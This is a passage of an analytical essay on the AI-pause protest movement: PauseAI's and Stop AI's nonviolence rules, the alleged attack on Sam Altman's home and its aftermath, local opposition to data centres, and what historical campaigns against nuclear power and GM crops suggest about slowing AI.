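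PauseAI gives both strategic and moral reasons for nonviolence. Its protest code warns that violence is the quickest way to "undermine our message", and its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* calls the attacks on Altman and his home "morally wrong".

### Stop AI's blockades and the break with its co-founder

Stop AI announced a sit-in at OpenAI's office gate for 21 October 2024. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), an organiser stressed that the sit-in would be peaceful and wrote, "We refuse to work with any activist who has other plans." In February 2025 police arrested three members, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

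Stop AI's protests could be aggressive without physical contact. That same month, according to Transformer, a Stop AI protester climbed on stage at a conference of effective altruists, a community that funds much AI safety work, and called a speaker a murderer. PauseAI's ban on verbal aggression would have prohibited this.

In September 2025, Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Two others fasted outside Google DeepMind in London. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that one of the London strikers stopped on the advice of two doctors after fainting.

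In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner, then 27, was threatening to go to several of the company's San Francisco offices to "murder people". Stop AI said that a senior member had made statements "renouncing nonviolence" and had assaulted another member who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. Goldman identifies the senior member as Kirchner and the other as Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders. Kirchner then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. The claims about his conduct remain allegations, and none of the reports includes a public response from him.

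Stop AI denounced the man, one of its founders, and warned the authorities and AI companies that he might be dangerous. The advocate who wrote *You can't trust violence* also called the companies' security teams. Stop AI enforced its rule within days, while the Clamshell Alliance had argued about its own for more than a year, but it is much easier to agree about threats to kill than about cutting a fence.

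If the allegations are true, Kirchner's break with the group also fits the idea that people are more likely to abandon a pledge of nonviolence made for strategic reasons than one made on principle. But one man's breakdown or change of mind is weak evidence, and nobody has established why he acted as he did.

The incident also caused trouble for PauseAI. PauseAI US said it had not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI was founded, and repeated its commitment to nonviolence and to obeying the law. Transformer pointed out that PauseAI had organised a 2024 protest with the man Stop AI was now accusing.

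Stop AI says it removed both its founders in 2025. Early that December, officers booked one of the two, Reichstadter, into San Francisco County Jail for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

### The firebombing of Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an outside gate on fire. Police say Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt at either place.

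OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that a federal complaint quotes the suspect's writing about "our impending extinction" from AI. Prosecutors allege that he carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses. According to Courthouse News, they also allege that he travelled from Texas intending to kill OpenAI CEO Sam Altman.

The state charges include attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. NBC Palm Springs' *Suspect Charged with Attempted Murder in Attack on OpenAI CEO* (2026) reported that prosecutors were also considering domestic terrorism charges.

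Moreno-Gama's lawyer told reporters the case was "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). But the judge called him a danger to the public and kept him in custody. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, Rodriguez reported in Newsday.

In July, the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The defence said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. The court also heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, or treatment instead of prosecution, but his lawyer was not then seeking it. Prosecutors had earlier complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. As of July, no court had decided whether he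 carried out the attack or what part, if any, his illness had played.

His known links to the protest groups are slight. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he joined its public chat server on Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about an ambiguous one. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI says he held no role, attended no events and received no support from the group, which banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as is usual after a ban, but stopped once the group realised investigators might need them.

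He had also joined Stop AI's online forum, where he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI says that members answered with a firm yes and that he then left, several months before the attack.

Both accounts come from groups with a strong interest in downplaying the connection, though the police could check them against the messages. If the accounts are accurate, the rules worked as far as they could. At Seabrook, organisers could insist that everyone on the site had trained and joined an affinity group. Nobody can require that of everyone on an open chat server, whose users may never attend a protest or see the pledge. Banning such a user protects the group's record, but the group then no longer knows what he is doing.

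### Whether alarm leads to violence

Critics blamed the movement's message as well as its membership checks. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers "even without explicit calls for violence". She accepted that Elmore never advocates violence but said Elmore raises the stakes.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He also thought it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. He saw more danger in ignoring their concerns, and cited the Luddites, who turned to violence after nobody listened to them.

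The groups say they prevent violence. PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, said nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

Both sides' claims are plausible, and one case is not enough to decide between them. The suspect had read warnings about extinction, which fits Weiss-Blatt's account. But he had found two peaceful groups and taken part in neither, so his case is a poor test of whether their protests can satisfy people who are desperate to act. If his lawyer is right about the psychosis, the case may also be very weak evidence of how healthy people respond to the warnings or the protests.

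Some organisations were already policing what their staff said. Earlier in 2025, the Center for AI Safety hired the podcaster John Sherman as its director of public engagement. Transformer reports that the Center parted ways with him after it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risks. The Center had organised a 2023 statement on AI risk that Altman supported, so it had a lot of credibility to lose.

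*You can't trust violence* argues that terrorism would make an AI disaster harder to prevent, in reply to the common taunt that anyone who really believed AI could kill everybody would already be bombing AI companies. Terrorism, it argues, would help critics discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. Governments might also start treating AI as a matter of national security, which would make public oversight and international agreements harder. The essay concedes that Chenoweth's studies covered different kinds of campaign, but offers the guess that nonviolence matters even more for a narrow policy goal.

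The argument answers the taunt, because a person can believe a danger is extreme and still refuse a method that would make it worse. Its predictions of a backlash are harder to check.

### What the attack cost peaceful campaigners

The first prediction came true the day the essay appeared, as critics on Twitter blamed AI safety advocates for the attack. Online commentators called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist", and PauseAI complained that "a handful of commentators" were using the case to make the whole movement look extremist. Elmore, who was on her way to lobby Congress when the attack happened, had to answer questions about it and said she felt smeared. Sizemore reported that some Stop AI members were anxious about being associated with the attack.

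This looks like a negative radical flank effect, except that the attacker did not belong to any part of the movement. But PauseAI itself says that only a few commentators made this accusation, and Goldman's article gave both groups plenty of room to reply and quoted Lubrano in their defence. Nobody has counted how much coverage repeated the accusation.

It is even less clear whether the public changed its mind. Stop AI's proposal cites 2023 polls by the AI Policy Institute in which 72% of Americans wanted AI development to slow down and 63% wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence. After the attack, PauseAI stated that most people already agreed that advanced AI development should be paused. The 2023 polls cannot show whether the attack reduced that support. A pollster would need to have asked the same or similar people the same question shortly before and after 10 April, as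 happened by chance with the 2016 Barcelona riot.

A pollster would also need to ask separately about the protesters, because experiments on extreme tactics found that people can turn against activists without turning against their cause. By the autumn, other events were also influencing opinion. In September, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over what he saw as the company's lack of accountability.

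### Marches, an occupation and a jail term

The attack did not stop the protests. On 11 July 2026, Stop the AI Race, which had also protested in the city in March, marched from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's headquarters. The marchers asked the head of every major AI company to promise to pause frontier development if every other major company credibly did the same. The novelist Robin Sloan joined because of the demand's "elegance" and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general, according to *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026). One marcher's account is weak evidence, but it agrees with Gamson's finding, from a study of American groups, that specific, limited goals help.

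A month later, about 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before police removed them, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). This occupation and the February 2025 protest at OpenAI's doors, where three people were arrested, were closer in size to the Clamshell Alliance's first small occupation than to its mass occupation of 1977.

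On 14 August 2026, Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley who had turned 69 the day before, surrendered at San Francisco's Hall of Justice to serve 14 days in jail (Shugerman 2026). She had organised a blockade of OpenAI's entrance with two other Stop AI activists, probably the one in February 2025. The title of Shugerman's article, *At 69, she's the first person jailed for protesting AI*, is slightly inaccurate, since Reichstadter had already been in the county jail on an accusation. Kaufmyn seems to be the first person a court has sentenced to jail for such a protest.

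The accusations against her ended in a conviction, unlike those against Kirchner and Moreno-Gama. *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), on the Israeli news site ynet, says that the jury did not accept that her fears about AI justified breaking the law. The California court that heard Hsiung's appeal over the poultry farms took a similar view of planned rescues.

Accounts of what she did differ in emphasis. *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026) says her crime was refusing to get up and leave when police broke up the blockade. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) says she had locked the company's doors. A locked door could trap people in a fire, which may be why the district attorney said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety to achieve their ends. A pledge not to hurt anyone does not specify how much risk protesters may create with a blockade.

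Her sentence was short, but it could still backfire on the authorities. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) reported it to readers in the Middle East. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, called the trial farcical because a 69-year-old woman was going to jail for nonviolent protest while the heads of AI companies, who admit that their products might cause human extinction, were not. Holdo, a political scientist who has written a book in favour of disruptive protest, also took her side.

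But these people already sympathised with her cause. At Seabrook the state had to house hundreds of prisoners for two weeks, and the governor gave in. A single prisoner in a county jail put no such pressure on San Francisco.

### Monitoring and a new hunger strike

Drawing on job advertisements and interviews with senior security officials at Anthropic, Boguslaw (2026) reported in *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* that the company was building a system to track activists near its executives and protests near its property. According to the report, the system would also predict incidents, and in some cases suspects would be reported to the police before any crime had taken place. Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment.

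Job advertisements are good evidence of what a company plans to do, but not of how many peaceful protesters it has watched. Holdo goes further and writes that Anthropic has begun "registering" anti-AI protesters. The timing also does not prove that the April attack prompted the plans, although a petrol bomb at a rival executive's home would give any company a reason to tighten security.

Stop AI itself warned companies and the authorities about Kirchner before he had attacked any of them, but it knew him and was responding to an alleged assault. A company that searches for possible attackers among strangers is likely to gather information about many people who have done nothing wrong, as British police did when they infiltrated lawful animal rights groups to look for saboteurs. PauseAI's promise to obey the law does not protect its members from being monitored in this way.

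On 2 December 2026, Elliot Callender, aged 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) contrasts the urgency of AI safety advocates' warnings with their reluctance to take drastic measures. Doubts about violence cannot fully explain that reluctance, since blockades and hunger strikes are nonviolent. PauseAI rejects blockades because they are illegal, but its protest code does not forbid hunger strikes. In France, a nine-day hunger strike helped secure the suspension of GM maize in 2008, but the government had reportedly already promised the strikers a ban.

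## Which historical lessons carry over to slowing or pausing AI

Building a reactor or planting a crop trial requires a particular site and usually a permit, so opponents know where to gather and which officials to press. AI companies also need land and permits for the data centres where they train and run their models, but a finished model is a set of files that its owner can copy to another building or country. The history of nuclear power and GM crops is therefore a good guide to campaigns against data centres but a much poorer one to campaigns for a pause in frontier AI.

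### Data centres as the new reactor sites

*The data center fight is going global* (Rogers, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear plant. Most opponents of the data centres gave environmental reasons, such as water use and noise, and some complained that nobody had asked for the community's consent.

Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition, reports in *Q1 2026* (2026) that local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives a total of 45 projects worth $68 billion for the next three months. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the number of active opposition groups had risen from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833. The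 project totals combine delayed and blocked projects, though, and a company that waits six months for a permit may still build everything it planned.

Opponents of data centres have mostly used ordinary politics. In January, Fortune (2026) described overflowing town meetings and a mayor who said messages to the city ran "999 to one against" a project. In Hermantown, Minnesota, residents found each other on social media, then learned to organise and knock on doors. Seattle adopted a moratorium after its council received more than 96,000 emails. Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed four council members who had supported a $6 billion data centre, and voters in Independence removed two over a tax break, according to OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026).

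Opponents then took the issue to the ballot. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted by about two to one to restrict future projects. *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) described the vote as the first of its kind. Monterey Park, California, banned data centres altogether, with 86% in favour in the count Governing reported. On 3 November, towns in ten states voted on nearly 40 measures. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, and that 77% of voters overall rejected the development. Citizens, rather than elected officials, had started more than half of the measures.

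The people of Seabrook also voted against their nuclear plant in 1976, but the company and the state went ahead anyway. Many of the 2026 votes changed zoning rules or city charters, which local officials have to follow. Data-centre opponents could change the law, so they have had little reason to cut fences, as Kitschelt's theory of open and closed political systems would predict.

Opponents of data centres have also gained powerful allies. In the spring, only Governor Janet Mills's veto stopped Maine from adopting a statewide moratorium, and in July New York became the first state to have one. According to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026), the incoming governors of Maine (Hannah Pingree) and Georgia have both called for a pause in construction. A network of political funds backed by AI investors spent millions on the November elections but achieved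 little. But Ruddock acknowledges that voters also cared about grocery prices and corruption. In September, Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) found limited evidence that data centres consistently decided elections.

A few people have used or threatened violence. On 6 April someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor, Ron Gibson, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Gibson was at home but unhurt, according to the *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) from ACLED, which tracks political violence. In May the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned because of death threats.

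The shooting had no clear benefit or cost for the opponents. It may have frightened some councillors into voting against projects, but the big wins came through public votes in which nobody had to fear for their safety. It also didn't turn enough voters against the cause to matter seven months later. Nobody seems to have surveyed Indianapolis before and after the attack, so smaller effects could have gone unnoticed.

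The effect on state repression is easier to see. As with animal rights, the authorities are watching people who have threatened nobody. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) obtained a report by a police intelligence centre that expected extremists to target data centres more, although it had no specific information about planned attacks on any near Philadelphia. The report cited internet users who wanted to "burn down" data centres, but also others who criticised them on environmental and economic grounds. Tom's Hardware describes leaked American documents on "anti-tech extremism" and quotes a civil rights lawyer, Spencer Reynolds, who says agencies have long treated strong opinions as precursors to violence. Police have also arrested residents at public meetings, one for speaking a few seconds too long.

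### What a blocked site leaves untouched

Delay helped to defeat the plant at Wyhl because demand for electricity meanwhile fell short of forecasts. Demand for computing is rising, and *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) reports that investment in data centres is still growing despite the blocked projects. Developers can also take their projects elsewhere. The German nuclear industry moved its reprocessing plans from Gorleben to Wackersdorf and then sent its fuel to France, and a data centre company looking for land, power and water has many more places to try.

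If enough places refused to host data centres, computing capacity would become scarcer and more expensive. That could slow frontier AI, because training the largest models takes a great many chips working together. But most local opponents want lower electricity bills and clean water rather than slower AI, and might accept a data centre that paid for its own power. A campaigner for a pause who joins them gains a large and popular movement, but the movement could declare victory while AI development continued elsewhere.

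Destroying property would do less to stop AI than it did to stop GM crops, because AI models can be copied. French activists destroyed so many GM crop trials that researchers moved their work abroad, and each new trial took a growing season. An AI company can keep copies of a model in several places, so damage to one building would not remove the model or what its makers had learned. Keeping data centres out of a country would not keep AI out either, since people can use models hosted elsewhere over the internet. Europe similarly kept most GM crops out of its fields but went on importing GM soya.

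A pause would also need rivals to agree. Germany could close its nuclear reactors whatever France did, but if one AI company stopped training, its competitors could overtake it and hire its staff. A government that stopped all its companies would worry about foreign ones. This is why the marchers in San Francisco in July 2026 asked each company to pause only if the others did. Pressure on a single target, the method that nearly closed Huntingdon Life Sciences, would at best remove one competitor. The national rivalry also makes it easy for opponents to accuse the movement of serving foreign interests. President Trump has called data-centre opposition a "China PR thing", according to the headline of a PolitiFact article listed by Data Center Watch, which adds that experts think this is exaggerated. A campaign associated with sabotage would probably find the accusation harder to rebut.

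A pause on AI may still be possible. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people have often delayed or abandoned strategically promising technologies that many of their contemporaries thought inevitable. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper analysis. The main difficulty is knowing why each technology was delayed or abandoned. Electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century, but if the reason was poor batteries, nobody showed restraint. A case supports Maas's argument only if someone could have built the technology profitably, or to military advantage, and chose not to. Even a strong case shows only that restraint is possible. Maas was not comparing protest tactics, so the collection cannot show whether nonviolence helped.

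The Sentience Institute, an American think tank, has published case studies of nuclear power and GM food for people who wanted the public to accept meat grown from animal cells. Campaigners against AI can use such studies for the opposite purpose, to learn what makes a technology vulnerable. They should be cautious, because shoppers who refused GM food could buy ordinary food instead and gave up very little, whereas many people already use AI at work every day.

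### Allies inside the companies

Farmers and environmental groups led the campaigns against GM crops, and few of them worked in biotechnology. By contrast, many AI researchers are themselves protesting, according to charlieh943, an Effective Altruism Forum contributor who studied the GM protests for lessons about pausing AI. A closer comparison may therefore be the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which veterans of the American atomic bomb project founded to warn about the weapons they had helped to build.

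Sharp's theory of power fits AI companies better than power stations, because an AI company depends on a fairly small number of skilled employees who could easily find other work. Some have already left in protest. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned of extinction, activists in Britain quickly organised a demonstration around the resignation. Employees would matter even more during a pause, because a government would need them to report secret training runs.

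The animal liberation movement shows how threats could damage these relationships. Intimidation drove out a few researchers but led others to organise in defence of animal research. An AI researcher with private doubts might likewise respond to a firebomb by siding with colleagues. Nobody has tested this on AI staff, and Stephan and Chenoweth did not find that nonviolent campaigns produced significantly more defections from security forces. Still, a campaign that needs employees to speak up has more to lose by frightening them than the Luddites had by frightening mill owners' staff, from whom they wanted at most silence.

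Campaigners for a pause also need lasting cooperation from officials. Opponents of a data centre can win by voting out a council, but a pause requires governments to write technical rules and negotiate with each other, probably for years. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, noted that many groups critical of AI distanced themselves from the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home and from violence generally. They had good reason to, since officials can stop meeting a group they connect with an attack.

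### When campaigners think time is short

The campaign at Gorleben lasted more than four decades, but some AI campaigners do not think they have four years. Huck interviewed an astrophysics student who believes AI could cause human extinction within two years and has put a degree on hold to try to prevent it. The student cries about it a few times a week, but so far has only handed out leaflets, given talks and helped PauseAI with lawful protests. This shows that a person can sincerely hold this belief without becoming violent.

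The belief that catastrophe is near can weaken a pledge of nonviolence made for strategic reasons. Someone who thinks peaceful campaigning would take ten years, and that catastrophe is two years away, may be tempted to try something drastic even if it will probably fail. But if the attempt discredits the campaign or drives away sympathetic officials, it lowers whatever chance remained of the pause that person wants. A shortage of time also doesn't make sabotage work against a technology that companies can copy and continue developing elsewhere.

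Fear of extinction may not move many people to act. Social Change Lab, a British research group, gave 3,467 people one of 11 arguments about AI's harms and asked how willing they were to act. Rogers, who works there, reports that environmental harm was the strongest predictor of willingness to act and extinction risk the weakest, and that anger was more closely associated with action than fear was. If these results hold outside the experiment, a movement that talks mainly about extinction will recruit a few very worried people. One that talks about water and electricity bills will be larger and its average member calmer, but its members may not care whether anyone trains a more powerful model.

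The forum contributor who studied the GM protests suggested that campaigners consider disrupting high-profile AI events, but not sabotaging chip production, and warned that confrontation could alienate allies in AI companies. Others put organisation first. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), Social Change Lab argued that AI protests were still scattered and local and had not yet formed a movement. PauseAI says that funders neglect movement-building even though it would make new rules more likely to succeed.

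The case for more disruption is reasonable if it is limited to blockades and sit-ins, which have sometimes helped other movements. But the lunch-counter sit-ins of 1960 hurt the businesses that could grant the students' demand, whereas an office blockade costs an AI company very little. The data-centre campaigns, which have won far more than the blockades of OpenAI, relied on votes and permits. Disruption would probably help a pause campaign most by drawing attention to it, and the campaign would then need to give the people it reached something specific to do.

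### The chance of at least one attack

Even a very peaceful movement may eventually have a violent supporter. Suppose each supporter has a 1 in 100,000 chance of committing an attack over some period. This rate is invented for illustration, since nobody knows the real one. If supporters act independently, the chance of at least one attack among *N* of them is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^*N*, which is about 10% for 10,000 supporters and about 63% for 100,000.

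The larger movement has more members than the smaller one, but they are no more dangerous. A single attack is therefore weak evidence that a movement is extreme or badly run, and a campaign large enough to win should expect to deal with one.

The real rate must vary widely between groups. If 71% of American adults, or roughly 190 million people, oppose a local data centre, the invented rate would imply about 1,900 attackers. There have been far fewer, so the rate among ordinary opponents must be much lower. It could be higher among isolated people who expect to die soon. Attacks may also inspire imitators, in which case they would cluster and the formula would no longer hold.

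Organisers can lower the risk of an attack, but not to zero. If they halved the invented rate, the chance of an attack among 100,000 supporters would fall from 63% to 39%. To lower it to 10%, they would have to prevent about nine attacks in ten. A pledge can help them exclude people who argue for violence, but it doesn't bind supporters who never sign it, and most supporters of a large cause never formally join anything.

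Moderators can warn people who post threats and report serious threats to the police, but they will miss some. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) found hundreds of posts about data centres on X and Reddit that used threatening language. These were a small fraction of the criticism, and most of the direct threats were against buildings rather than people. Many of the writers used memes, emojis or deliberate misspellings to get past moderation. Strict moderators would also catch a lot of people who were only venting, and banned users may move to a forum where nobody objects to talk of violence.

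Promptly condemning a first attack can't prevent it, but may discourage a second if would-be imitators care what the movement thinks of them. It also helps outsiders tell peaceful campaigners from the attacker, especially if reporters and officials already know the group's record. They are much less likely to believe a group they first hear about on the day of an attack, however firmly it condemns the violence.
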